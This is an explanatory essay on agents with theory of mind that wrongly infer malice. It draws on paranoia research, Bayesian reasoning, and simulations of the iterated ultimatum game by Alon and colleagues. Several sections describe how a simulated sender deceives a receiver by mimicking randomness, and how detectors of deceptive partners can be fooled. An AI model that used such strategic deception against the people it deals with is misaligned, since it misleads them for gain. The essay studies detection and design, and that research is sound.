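# When agents that model other minds see malice that is not there

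## What counts as a false inference of malice

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants and intends, and so predict what it will do. People rely on it constantly, and designers build versions of it into software that must cooperate or compete with others. An agent with theory of mind can detect deception, but it can also wrongly conclude that someone means it harm when that person made a mistake, did not notice, or was only looking after themselves. Psychologists have studied this error for decades in work on paranoia and hostile attribution, and computer scientists began studying it in artificial agents in 2023.

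*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example. You wave to a friend in the street, and the friend does not wave back. The friend has not seen you, but you cannot know that. You might guess it, or you might think that your friend saw you and chose to ignore you. Or you might think that your friend followed you there, planning to upset you by pretending not to see you.

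All of these readings explain the missing wave, but they attribute different amounts of thinking to the friend. A friend who ignores you must at least have you in mind, and one who stages the encounter must also have worked out what you would believe when they passed you and that it would hurt. Beliefs about someone else's beliefs are called nested beliefs, and Alon and colleagues call the number of layers an agent's depth of mentalizing (DoM), starting at -1 for an agent that models no one. The real friend, who walked on without any regard to you, has a DoM of -1. Over-mentalizing means explaining behaviour by deeper reasoning than the other person actually did, so you over-mentalize whether you conclude that the friend ignored you or that they plotted against you. Only theplot clearly involves a wish to hurt you. Over-mentalizing can also produce a flattering error, such as mistaking someone's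 absent-mindedness for elaborate tact.

### Where the problem comes from

*Paranoia and the social representation of others* (Raihani and Bell, 2017) gives the standard two-part definition of paranoia, in which a person has unfounded ideas that harm will come to them and believes that others intend that harm. Only the second part involves theory of mind, since someone can wrongly expect a bridge to collapse without attributing an intention to anyone.

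Milder examples are common at work. Roderick Kramer, a social psychologist, studied distrust inside organisations in *The sinister attribution error* (1994). He built on the finding that people who feel under scrutiny overestimate how much attention others pay to them, and so take others' behaviour too personally. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014), he describes an employee who is left out of a meeting and decides that the whole group discussed it and voted to exclude them.

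The evidence that suspicious people are bad at theory of mind is weak. Raihani and Bell point to a meta-analysis of theory of mind in schizophrenia that found no overall association with paranoia. *Between Prudence and Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) proposed nearly the opposite. It simulated agents with different depths of theory of mind and reported that those whose theory of mind was too sophisticated for the situation became paranoid, losing trust and reward. The paper was presented at a machine-learning workshop on theory of mind and discussed the result in light of both psychiatry and AI safety. Alon, Schulz and colleagues developed the argument in a 2024 paper with simulations of an iterated ultimatum game, in which one player repeatedly proposes a split of money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The simulations show that an artificial agent can go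 wrong in this way, but the 2024 paper ends by proposing experiments on people, so its account of clinical paranoia remains a hypothesis.

A designer could avoid false inferences of malice by leaving theory of mind out, but this can make the agent a worse teammate. Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, had people play a cooking game with a software partner. One version of the partner planned its own work well but ignored its teammate's intentions. The other inferred from the teammate's last move which task they were heading for, and dropped that task itself if the teammate was closer. People paired with the second version scored about 122 points more than those paired with the first, in a game where a dish served the instant it appeared on the order list earned 150.

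That agent could not have suspected anyone of malice, because the only intentions it considered were kitchen tasks and its designers assumed its partner would cooperate. An agent that may meet cheats needs a malicious type, where a type is one hypothesis about what kind of agent the other is. Once a designer adds that type, the agent can suspect malice falsely.

How deeply the agent should then reason is a separate choice. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2025) splits theory of mind into two steps. The first is deciding whether and how deeply to mentalize, and the second is drawing the right inference at that depth. The paper criticises much work on language models for testing only the second step. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that coordination between language-model agents depends on matching the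 partner's depth of reasoning.

### One act, several explanations

Suppose a partner receives $10 to divide with you, keeps $8 and passes on $2. At least five explanations fit.

| Explanation | Meaning | How it leads to the $8–$2 split |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent | The aim of making another worse off | The partner wants you to have less |
| Self-interest | The aim of doing well oneself, which may harm another as a side effect | The partner wants the $8, and your loss comes with it |
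| Negligence | Failing to take the care that the situation calls for | The partner skipped the instructions and never learned that your pay depended on the choice |
| Accident | An outcome that no one aimed at and that ordinary care would not have prevented | The partner entered $5 and a software fault changed it |
| Strategic deception | Causing a false belief in another agent in order to gain by it | The partner told you there was only $4 to share, so that $2 would look like half |

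Deception is a means that an agent can use to harm others or to serve its own interests. The partner who lies about the pot most likely just wants more money. Similarly, the deceptive agents in Alon and colleagues' simulations maximise their own reward and gain nothing from manipulation itself, yet they describe the over-suspicious agent as believing that its partner is trying to "trick them maliciously". In the terms used here, that agent has wrongly inferred strategic deception, but it may not have inferred any wish to harm.

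The line between self-interest and harmful intent is the hardest to draw from behaviour, and Raihani and Bell built their study around it. They used the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has to accept. Since the receiver cannot retaliate, the divider has no tactical reason to be generous or mean, which rules out some other explanations. A divider who keeps everything may want the money or may want the other player to go without, so Raihani and Bell asked participants to rate the two motives on separate scales. They note that dividers in this game give away 28 per cent on average, so the partner who sends $2 out of $10 is a little stingy but not unusual.

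Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains that criminal law distinguishes direct intent, where the person aimed at the outcome, from oblique intent, which covers side effects of what the person aimed at. Oblique intent often carries the same culpability. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) gives a good reason for this in the case of algorithms, which is that unacceptable outcomes can pass as unintended side effects if intent covers only what an actor aimed at. Recklessness and negligence differ from both kinds of intent because their definitions include an objective standard, one outside the actor's own mind.

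It can be right, then, to treat a ruthless partner like a malicious one when assigning blame, but it is a mistake when predicting what the partner will do next. If you offer an option that leaves the partner with their $8 and gives you $5, a purely self-interested partner has no reason to refuse it, but a partner who wants you to have less does. An agent that classes both as hostile will give up on people it could have bargained with.

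### Hits, misses and the weight of evidence

When an agent must judge its partner either malicious or benign, there are four possible outcomes. Judging a malicious partner malicious is a hit, and judging that partner benign is a miss. Judging a benign partner malicious is a false alarm, and judging that partner benign is correct trust. This scheme comes from signal detection theory, the study of how observers pick out a signal from noise. *Disruption of Epistemic Trust in Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025) explains that the results depend on sensitivity, which is how well the observer can tell signal from noise, and response bias, which is how readily the observer reports a signal. An agent can therefore reduce its false alarms by becoming more reluctant to accuse, but it will then miss more malicious partners and be no better at telling them from benign ones.

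Agents can also err by inferring too little malice. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that language models attributed less self-interest and less harmful intent to a whistleblower than people did.

The four outcomes depend on what the partner is really like, and the agent does not know that when it judges. To ask whether its belief was reasonable, one needs a standard that uses only the evidence it had. Bayes' rule is the usual one. The prior is the probability that the agent gives to a type before seeing the partner act. The likelihood is the probability that a partner of that type would act in this way. The posterior is the probability of the type once the agent has taken the act into account:

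P(malicious | act) = P(act | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(act)

Here P(act) is how often the act occurs across all partners, malicious and benign. In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) say that people do not routinely perform this calculation. The rule is a benchmark, and a belief is biased if it systematically departs from it.

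Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 partners are malicious, a base rate of 5 per cent, and that 90 per cent of malicious partners and 40 per cent of benign ones keep most of the money. Then 45 malicious partners and 380 benign ones keep most of it, so someone whose partner does this should put the probability of malice at 45 in 425, or about 11 per cent. That is about twice the base rate, but the partner is still very probably benign.

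If the partner keeps most of the money four times running, counting each split as fresh evidence raises the posterior probability of malice to about 57 per cent. This assumes that each round is a new draw. If partners instead have fixed habits, so that whoever keeps most of the money once always does, the later rounds add no evidence and the correct probability stays at 11 per cent. An agent can therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still reach a false belief, because it has assumed that a merely greedy person would have relented by now.

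Observers can also easily mistake a good fit for good evidence. Malice would explain almost any unwelcome act, such as a friend's failure to wave. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026), a formal account of how people infer beliefs, makes the general point that when several explanations fit a behaviour well, an observer may be confident that the behaviour makes sense without being entitled to confidence in any one explanation. Whether an inference of malice is justified depends on how much better malice predicts the act than the alternatives do, and on how common malice is to begin with.

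Leaving out the base rate can be disastrous. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) imagine an airport guard who treats a style of dress as a sign of terrorism because an estimated 99 per cent of terrorists and 20 per cent of peaceable people dress that way. If the guard compares only those two figures, he stops everyone so dressed and produces a huge number of false alarms. Even if one passenger in ten were a terrorist, which McKay and Efferson call a radical overestimate, a passenger dressed that way would have only about a 35 per cent chance of being one (odds of 0.55). A guard who stopped only passengers more likely than not to be terrorists would therefore stop nobody, making far fewer errors but being useless. Counting errors cannot settle what the guard should do, because missing a terrorist and stopping a peaceable passenger do different amounts of harm.

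### Biased belief and cautious action

Efferson and colleagues distinguish beliefs in error from choices in error. A belief is in error when the available evidence does not fully justify it. A choice can be in error because it was poor given what the person knew at the time, or only in the sense that it turned out badly. In cases of suspicion, these three kinds of error look alike from outside.

In the earlier example, a partner made one mean split, and the evidence supported an 11 per cent probability of malice. An agent that is 60 per cent sure of malice after seeing that split has over-attributed it, even if the partner later proves to be malicious, because the agent was right by luck.

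Another agent correctly estimates an 11 per cent chance that its partner is malicious, and refuses to lend the partner its savings because it judges that risk of ruin too high. Similarly, a walker in Efferson and colleagues' example steps carefully around a long dark object that is probably a stick, because treating a snake as a stick is the worse mistake. Such caution can be excessive, for instance if the agent also refuses to lend a pencil. The fault would then lie in its decision threshold, the probability of malice above which it acts as if the other were malicious, and correcting its inferences would not help.

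The remaining agent has collected a good deal of evidence, all of it pointing to malice, and correctly puts the probability of malice at 95 per cent. One in twenty partners with that record is benign, and this is one of them. The agent has raised a false alarm without reasoning badly. Efferson and colleagues call the equivalent in gambling "a good bet with a bad outcome". Only the agent that believed more than its evidence supported has over-attributed malice, and counting false alarms will not identify it.

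Behaviour alone does not show that an agent has falsely inferred malice. McKay and Efferson complain that researchers on evolved biases have repeatedly treated lopsided behaviour as proof of lopsided belief. Their counterexample is coughing. People cough far more often than they face a real threat, but a cough does little harm compared with disease, so the excess requires no distortion in how the body processes information. In their model, a decision maker can come to avoid the more harmful error more often by thinking the danger likelier, by thinking the error more harmful, or by growing more confident that the two errors differ in harm. Endless combinations of these give the same behaviour. To show that a belief is biased, researchers need a situation in which the biased belief and the justified one would lead to different choices.

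The builder of an artificial agent can sometimes read the agent's inferences directly. Lim and colleagues' kitchen agent computes an explicit probability for each thing its teammate might be doing, and anyone with access to the program can read that number alongside the action the agent took. An agent that only acts or talks leaves no such record, so whoever judges it has to design a situation in which its behavior reveals what it inferred.

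## Building a model of the other agent, and how deep reasoning misleads it

If a builder wants to read an agent's inferences about its partner, the agent needs an explicit model of that partner. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005), Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi gave a general method for building one, called the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or interactive POMDP. An ordinary POMDP describes a single agent that has to act without knowing the exact state of its surroundings, such as a robot with a poor map. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, revises those probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the best expected result. In the interactive version, the agent is also uncertain about which models describe the other agents, so it infers a partner's goals much as the robot infers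 the position of a wall.

### From an observed act to a plan

The designer starts by listing types of agent. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) defines a type as an agent's persona, which covers what it wants and what it can perceive, together with its beliefs. In the iterated ultimatum game, a receiver might list three types of sender: one that makes random offers, one that insists on a small gain for itself and one that insists on a large gain. The receiver gives each type a prior probability.

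Every type also needs a rule that gives the probability of each act, because otherwise the agent could learn nothing from what its partner does. When the partner acts, the agent updates the probability of every type by Bayes' rule. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a goal from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. If the partner is also forming beliefs, the agent's own last move has changed them, so the agent must revise its picture of both the partner's goals and its beliefs.

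To plan, the agent simulates how each type of partner would respond to each possible action, and weights the results by how likely it currently thinks each type is. Suppose two rounds of the game remain and the sender offers 0.1. A responsive sender would offer 0.3 next time if refused and 0.1 again if accepted, while a random sender would offer 0.5 on average either way. A receiver that is 80 per cent sure its partner is responsive expects 0.34 in total from refusing and 0.28 from accepting, so it refuses. A receiver with the same goal that is only 20 per cent sure expects 0.46 from refusing and 0.52 from accepting, so it accepts.

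The agent then chooses by a softmax rule, which makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(value / temperature). A higher temperature makes the choice more random. If one action is worth 0.1 more than another, an agent with a temperature of 0.01 takes the better one about 22,000 times as often as the worse one, while an agent with a temperature of 1.0 takes it only about 1.1 times as often. An observer can infer little about the goals of a partner with a high temperature, because the partner's choices barely depend on them.

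An agent built this way can only recognise types its designer listed. Its probabilities always add up to one, so if the partner's true type is missing, the probability goes to whichever listed type predicts the partner's behaviour least badly.

### What each depth can represent

A type can contain nested beliefs, so the designer has to decide where to stop the nesting. That limit is the agent's depth of mentalizing. In Alon and colleagues' 2024 simulations, senders have odd depths and receivers have even ones, so each agent can be paired with a partner exactly one level below it.

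| Depth | What the agent represents | Role | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoM(-1) | Nothing about the partner's mind | Sender | Offers at random, or reacts to the last reply by a fixed rule |
| DoM(0) | What the partner wants | Receiver | Works out the sender's type from its offers and refuses offers to push them up |
| DoM(1) | What the partner wants, and what the partner believes about it | Sender | Picks offers that give a DoM(0) receiver a false belief |
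| DoM(2) | What the partner believes about its beliefs | Receiver | Recognises the DoM(1) sender's deception and deceives it in return |

None of these agents can model a partner that reasons more deeply than it does. Alon and colleagues attribute this limit to self-reference, because an agent modelling a deeper partner would have to model itself from outside, including the model it was using. A DoM(0) receiver therefore cannot work out that a DoM(1) sender is deceiving it, but it may notice that its predictions keep failing. Anomaly detection is based on noticing such failures.

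No such barrier stops an agent from modelling partners at lower depths. A DoM(2) agent could consider that its partner models no one. The 2024 simulations nonetheless use a strict level-k model, in which an agent at depth k assumes that its partner is at depth k - 1. The one exception is that the DoM(2) receiver also considers a random sender, because the DoM(1) sender deceives by exploiting that possibility. The DoM(2) receiver does not consider a simple sender that reacts to replies.

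### The simulated ultimatum games

Each game in the 2024 study lasted 12 rounds, with one unit of money to split in each. If a_S is the share offered to the receiver, and a_R is 1 when the receiver accepts and 0 when it refuses, the two players' utilities were:

u_S = (1 − a_S − η_S) × a_R

u_R = (a_S − η_R) × a_R

Here η is the least an agent will accept for itself, not a threshold for acting on suspicion. It was 0.1 or 0.5 for senders and 0 or 0.35 for receivers. A sender with η_S = 0.5 gets a utility of 0.2 if its offer of 0.3 is accepted, but an accepted offer of 0.6 would leave it worse off than a refusal. Alon and colleagues set the softmax temperature at 0.01, discounted future rewards by 1 per cent a round, and averaged results over 20 random seeds for each pairing.

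The simulations used two kinds of DoM(-1) sender. The random sender draws every offer from a uniform distribution and ignores the replies. The threshold sender raises its offer after a refusal, up to the limit set by η_S, and treats an acceptance as a sign that it offered too much. At such a low temperature, it starts by offering nothing.

Because of that opening, the DoM(0) receiver can usually identify the kind of sender from one offer. It refuses a threshold sender's offers until they stop improving or reach the level it wants, which takes about six rounds. With a random sender, it accepts any offer above its own minimum, since refusing cannot change what the sender does next.

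A DoM(1) sender can simulate all of this, so it can predict that the receiver will take any opening offer above zero as a sign of a random sender and stop bargaining. It therefore opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, then drops to the smallest offer the receiver will accept and stays there. The lack of variation doesn't alert the receiver, because under a uniform distribution twelve identical offers are exactly as likely as any other particular sequence of twelve. In their study of anomaly detection, which used a temperature of 0.1, Alon and colleagues found that a sender using this strategy kept between 40 and 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

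The DoM(2) receiver simulates the DoM(1) sender, so it correctly suspects the trick and bluffs in return. A receiver whose minimum is 0 refuses low offers as if its minimum were 0.35, and the sender believes it because it thinks it is facing a DoM(0) receiver. The bluff makes the sender with η_S = 0.5 raise its offers but has little effect on the sender with η_S = 0.1, which was already fairly generous. The sender still comes out ahead overall, since it never needs to offer more than 0.4. But its margin is smaller than against a DoM(0) receiver, so deeper reasoning protects the receiver here.

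The DoM(2) receiver takes about 5 rounds on average to recognise a sender that really is random, compared with 2 for the DoM(0) receiver. During the extra rounds, it has reason to refuse low offers to put pressure on a sender that might be deceiving it. A random sender does not respond to pressure, so the receiver loses the amount on offer each time it refuses. In the 2023 pilot study, with 10 rounds and a temperature of 0.05, the DoM(2) receiver showed the same delay and lost money because of it.

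Nitay Alon, who led both studies, says on his website that the pilot found that very deep agents classify random ones as sophisticated deceivers. This is stronger than what the simulations show, because the deep receiver does eventually conclude that its random partner is random. The pilot measured how many rounds the receiver needed to become 99 per cent certain of this.

### A toy version of the delay

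A small calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than results from the simulations, shows where the delay comes from. Suppose a receiver considers two types of sender. The random sender makes each of the 11 offers from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, with probability 1/11. The mimic, a self-interested sender that imitates a random one, opens with 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, each with probability 1/4. After that it offers 0.1 with probability 0.8 and each of the other ten offers with probability 0.02.

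The sender is random and offers 0.4, then 0.7, then 0.2. The 0.4 offer is 2.75 times as likely from the mimic as from the random sender (1/4 divided by 1/11), so a receiver that began with even odds now assigns the mimic a probability of 73 per cent. The next two offers are each 0.22 times as likely from the mimic as from the random sender (0.02 divided by 1/11).

| Offer | How much likelier from the mimic | P(mimic), starting at 50% | P(mimic), starting at 5% |
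|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.75 times | 73% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 0.22 times | 38% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.22 times | 12% | under 1% |

With the mimic on its list, the receiver doubts an innocent sender for a round or two, and how serious the doubt becomes depends on chance. In 7 games out of 11, a random sender's first offer is either 0 or at least 0.5, and the receiver immediately rules out the mimic. But if the second offer in the example had been 0.1 instead of 0.7, the receiver's estimate of the probability of a mimic would have risen to 96 per cent.

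The right-hand column uses the same evidence but a lower prior: one sender in twenty is a mimic. With that prior, the receiver never has serious grounds for suspicion. So the inference in the middle column is unjustified only if its prior of even odds was unreasonable.

This applies to the simulated DoM(2) receiver as well. Alon and colleagues gave their agents flat priors. If the DoM(2) receiver spreads its prior evenly over the random sender and the two DoM(1) senders, it starts out two-thirds sure that it faces a deceiver. Taking five rounds to overcome such a prior may be sensible, but whether the prior is sensible depends on how common deceivers are. The simulations can't show how common they are, because Alon and colleagues chose the sender for each game. The receiver's slowness does show that a strategy suited to deceivers costs money when none is present.

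### When the true type is missing

The DoM(2) receiver makes a different mistake with the threshold sender, one that no prior over its list of types could prevent. This sender opens by offering nothing and raises its offer only when refused. A DoM(1) sender pretending to be random opens with 0.1 to 0.4, so an opening offer of nothing doesn't fit a deceiver. The only other type on the receiver's list is the random sender, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random and accepts most of them.

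The toy receiver would make the same mistake after a single offer of 0. Its mimic never opens with 0, so the receiver would become certain that the sender is random.

Once it accepts, the receiver cannot find out that it was wrong. The sender would have raised its offers after a refusal, but the receiver sees no point in refusing. In a simplified version where the sender adds 0.1 after each refusal, up to 0.5, a receiver that refused the first five offers would collect 0.5 in each of the remaining seven rounds, or 3.5 in total. One that refused the opening offer of nothing but then settled for 0.1 would collect at most 1.1. The DoM(0) receiver, which has a simpler model of other minds, bargains successfully with this sender because its list contains this sender's type.

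Alon and colleagues compare the way their receiver shuts out contrary evidence to the bias against disconfirming evidence in people with persecutory delusions. The behaviour is similar, but the receiver is protecting a belief that nobody is pursuing any goal, which is close to the opposite of a persecutory belief. They also describe the receiver's state as a form of helplessness, which fits the result much better.

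### How far this resembles paranoia

The simulated receivers cannot be paranoid in Raihani and Bell's sense, because none of the senders they consider wants them to lose. To represent harmful intent, a designer would have to add a sender whose utility falls as the receiver's earnings rise. This would change how the receiver should play. Refusing a low offer pressures a greedy sender, who loses its own share, but a sender that cared only about keeping the receiver poor would be content with a refusal. Alon and colleagues left out social preferences of this general kind, such as a dislike of inequality, to isolate the effect of depth of reasoning, and they suggest adding them in later work.

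The comparison still has some merit. A DoM(2) receiver facing a random sender wrongly believes that its partner is exploiting it on purpose, and it can lose money as a result. Many everyday suspicions are like this, and people who suspect a salesman of lying seldom think he wants to make them poorer. But the receiver's suspicion fades within a few rounds as evidence comes in, whereas clinical delusions are notoriously resistant to evidence.

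Alon and colleagues also show that an agent can over-mentalize without being suspicious. They repeated the games at temperature 1.0, where the senders' choices are very noisy. By the formulas above, a threshold sender choosing among 11 opening offers would pick 0 about 14 per cent of the time and 1 about 5 per cent of the time, while a random sender picks each offer 9 per cent of the time. A single offer hardly distinguishes the two, and the DoM(0) receiver could barely identify its partner. A DoM(1) sender still fooled the receiver but left it less certain.

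When the DoM(2) receiver faced a random sender in this noisier world, it was again wrong about its partner. It inferred a DoM(1) sender with a low minimum, because the offers were too high for a sender that insisted on keeping half. It therefore believed that the sender was modeling its mind, although a random sender models no one. But it attributed the erratic offers to clumsy execution rather than trickery, and Alon and colleagues describe the sender it inferred as benign.

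They conclude that noise is necessary for false suspicion but not enough, since the agent must also take the noise to be deliberate. The contrast between the two runs supports this, though they tried few temperatures. The pilot's result at 0.05 resembles the one at 0.01, so the change must come between 0.05 and 1.0, but the simulations do not show whether it is sudden or gradual. An agent therefore needs to be designed with a realistic estimate of how often its partners slip, because one that expects nearly perfect execution will interpret every slip as deliberate.

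The simulated receiver picks the reply with the highest expected reward, with a little softmax noise, so when it refuses an innocent offer or accepts a bad one, it does so because of what it believes. None of its losses come from a separate tendency to be too cautious, and making it bolder or more timid would not correct the beliefs behind them.

### Allowing for several depths at once

One remedy that Alon and colleagues propose is for the agent to stop assuming that every partner reasons exactly one level below it. The idea comes from *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), which was written to explain why people in experiments often don't play as game theory predicts.

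Camerer and colleagues give the example of a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasoned perfectly, and expected the same of everyone else, they would all choose 0. Real groups average between 20 and 35 on their first attempt. Camerer and colleagues explain this by supposing that people reason through different numbers of steps. A step-0 player picks at random, and a player at step k responds to a mixture of players at steps 0 to k − 1. The share of players at each step follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ is the average number of steps. They found that a τ of about 1.5 fits the data from many games.

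Step 0 corresponds roughly to DoM(-1), so a DoM(2) agent is at step 3. If players average 1.5 steps, a step-3 player expects 28 per cent of its partners to be at step 0, 41 per cent at step 1 and 31 per cent at step 2. Under the strict rule, it would expect all of them to be at step 2. Camerer and colleagues point out that the strict rule makes beliefs less accurate the more deeply a player thinks. A strict step-5 player would expect everyone to be at step 4, where fewer than 5 per cent of players are. In the mixture, deeper players have more accurate beliefs. However, the strict version fits the experimental data about as well, so the case for the mixture is weaker as a description of people than as a design.

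The mixture would probably fix the helplessness. If the toy receiver also considers a threshold sender that always opens with 0, and gives all three types the same prior, an opening offer of 0 puts the threshold sender at 92 per cent, and the receiver knows that it should refuse. The mixture does much less to shorten the delay in recognising a random sender. An opening offer of 0.4 rules out the threshold sender, but the receiver still puts the mimic at 73 per cent and the random sender at 27 per cent, as before. To shorten that delay, the mixture has to give deceivers a smaller share of the prior. Camerer and colleagues' average can't be used to set that share, because it describes how far people think ahead, and many people who could deceive a partner don't want to.

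*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) builds a mixture of this kind for artificial agents. It also treats the average depth as unknown and gives it a Gamma prior, a standard choice for a quantity that must be positive. This is sensible for an agent that moves between settings, because an average estimated from laboratory games may be badly wrong for a market full of professional negotiators or one full of simple scripts.

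### What the extra models cost

Alon and colleagues warn that inference takes more computation with a mixture. The increase comes from the nesting. If an agent considers M types of partner, each of which considers M types in turn, and so on through l levels, it may have to solve something like M^l planning problems. With three types and three levels, that is 27 problems. Planning ahead adds more computation, since 11 offers and 2 replies give 22 possible outcomes per round, and about 1.3 × 10^16 possible games of 12 rounds.

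The DoM(1) and DoM(2) agents in the 2024 simulations plan by sampling possible futures rather than checking them all. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) describes a related method for beliefs, called the interactive particle filter. It represents a belief as a limited set of samples, each with its own samples of what the partner believes, and so on down through the levels. The paper reports that this eases the problem of having too many possible beliefs but does not address the problem of having too many possible plans.

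*AutoToM* (2025), a system that answers questions about what characters in a scene believe and want, reduces the computation further. For questions about nested beliefs, it samples one possible state at each level and reasons as if the character had that state in mind, so the computation no longer multiplies from level to level. But a single sample carries no information about uncertainty. If an agent thought a partner had a 12 per cent chance of being a mimic, about one sample in eight would lead it to reason as though the partner certainly was one. That may do little harm when answering a question about a story, but an agent deciding whether to trust someone would want many samples.

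In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), a summary of his doctoral research, Alon calls the move to a mixture possible but "still computationally demanding". He lists getting agents to adapt their depth of reasoning to the partner and the situation as work in progress.

### Adjusting depth to the partner

The other remedy Alon and colleagues suggest is to let an agent adjust how deeply it reasons. The agent would still be able to reason deeply, but would reason less deeply once it had learned that a partner was not trying to deceive it. They speculate that people with psychiatric symptoms may be slow to do this.

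Mu and colleagues have built a working version for agents based on language models. Their agent simulates three partners. The ToM-0 partner treats others as part of the environment, like a DoM(-1) agent, and the ToM-1 and ToM-2 partners each add a level. Before every move, each simulated partner predicts what the real one will do, and the agent acts on one of those predictions. In one version, it always uses the prediction of the simulated partner with the fewest past errors. In the other, it chooses a simulated partner at random according to their weights. Each wrong prediction multiplies that partner's weight by about 0.37, so three errors reduce it to about 5 per cent of its original value. The weighted version works better with a partner whose depth of reasoning changes.

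Their tests with fixed depths show how badly agents can do when their depths are mismatched. In one game, two agents each choose A or B and earn 5 points if their choices differ. Pairs one level apart scored the maximum of 75. Two ToM-1 agents scored 0 because each predicted the other's move in the same way and made the same adjustment, like two people who keep stepping aside in the same direction in a corridor. A ToM-2 agent paired with a ToM-0 agent scored between 0 and 22, depending on its role and on how much of the partner's past play the agents could see. These failures involve no suspicion, since the two players always receive the same reward and neither could gain by deceiving the other.

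*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) applies adjustable depth of reasoning to rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Its model player keeps a probability for each level of reasoning its opponent might be using, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and responds to the average prediction. Separate parameters set how deeply the player can reason and how sensitive it is to evidence about the opponent's level. This separation matters for diagnosing false suspicion because a player who over-mentalizes may reason no more deeply than usual but be slow to notice that the opponent is simple.

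Both systems use another agent's past behaviour to judge how deeply it reasons, which makes them vulnerable when that agent can gain by deceiving them. The DoM(1) sender in the ultimatum game succeeds because its opening offer makes it look random. If an agent grows less suspicious after a run of harmless moves, a patient deceiver has a reason to make those moves, but an agent that never grows less suspicious will again treat random senders as mimics. Mu and colleagues' cooperative games cannot show how to strike that balance, because no player in them would exploit a trusting partner.

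## Detecting malicious intent from behaviour

A patient deceiver can act exactly like an innocent partner for a while, so an agent needs a way to judge from the behaviour it has seen so far whether its partner means harm. Designers can choose from four main methods, which use different information and give false alarms for different kinds of innocent behaviour.

| Method | Input | Computation | Innocent behaviour that sets it off |
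|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | The partner's actions and the options it passed over | How much better a hostile goal predicts the actions than a benign one | Slips, and benign goals that the designer did not list |
| Incentive check | A statement or offer, and what each side stands to gain | Whether the partner would profit from deceiving | A true statement that happens to benefit the speaker |
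| Anomaly detection | A history of actions and rewards | Whether any known type would plausibly have produced that history | Anything unusual, including generosity |
| Language-model classifier | Messages or action logs | A label or score for malice | Repetition, caution and other habits that attackers imitate |

### Comparing goals

The simulated receivers used goal inference to work out a sender's type from its offers. Researchers also call this inverse planning, or goal recognition when the observer picks from a fixed list of goals.

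To detect malice this way, the observer must compare at least one hostile goal with at least one benign goal. Suppose your partner is either purely self-interested or spiteful, and a spiteful partner would give up 50 cents to make you lose a dollar. Your partner chooses between two ways of paying you both, using the softmax rule with a temperature of $1. These illustrative numbers give the following probabilities.

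| The partner chose | It turned down | Probability if self-interested | Probability if spiteful | How much likelier from spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 for itself, $2 for you | $5 each | 95% | 99% | 1.04 times |
| $8 for itself, $2 for you | $8 for itself, $5 for you | 50% | 82% | 1.6 times |
| $7 for itself, nothing for you | $8 for itself, $5 for you | 27% | 82% | 3 times |

If a partner keeps $8 and gives you $2 when it could have split the money evenly, that is almost no evidence of spite, because a greedy partner would nearly always do the same. The same split is stronger evidence if the partner could have given you $5 and still kept $8. The strongest evidence is a partner paying a dollar to leave you with nothing. An observer that records what its partner did, but not what else the partner could have done, cannot tell these cases apart.

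The observer's estimate of noise matters just as much. If the observer assumes a temperature of 10 cents instead of $1, a spiteful partner becomes about 22,000 times likelier than a self-interested one to make the choice in the bottom row. An observer that began with a 5 per cent suspicion of spite would end up 99.9 per cent sure of it, compared with 14 per cent at the higher temperature. If the partner had simply pressed the wrong button, the observer would be almost certain of spite that wasn't there.

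An observer can also mistakenly infer malice because it hasn't considered the benign explanation. Suppose a partner thought the second figure on the screen was a fee and chose the option with no fee. The partner would look spiteful to an observer that had considered only greed and spite.

Deceivers can also exploit goal inference. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, the journal version of their study of anomaly detection, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) point out that existing goal-recognition methods allow for a malign agent but assume that the observer can infer its intent from its actions. The DoM(1) sender in the ultimatum game breaks this assumption by choosing actions that lead the observer to infer the wrong type.

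One response is to give less weight to evidence that a deceiver could fake. In his summary of his doctoral research, Alon describes a simulated buyer that feigns interest in the item it wants less to mislead the seller about its preferences. A seller that foresees this learns to disregard the buyer's behaviour, so watching the buyer hardly changes its beliefs. This protects the seller without it having to accuse anyone, but an honest buyer then cannot show the seller what it wants either.

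### Checking for a motive

In an incentive check, an agent considers whether its partner would gain from deceiving it. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2023), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, propose that people use the same kind of reasoning to tell lies and to catch them. A liar estimates how likely the listener is to detect each possible lie, and the listener works out whether the speaker would lie and, if so, how. They had earlier described the liar's problem as balancing gain against plausibility, in *Designing good deception* (2019).

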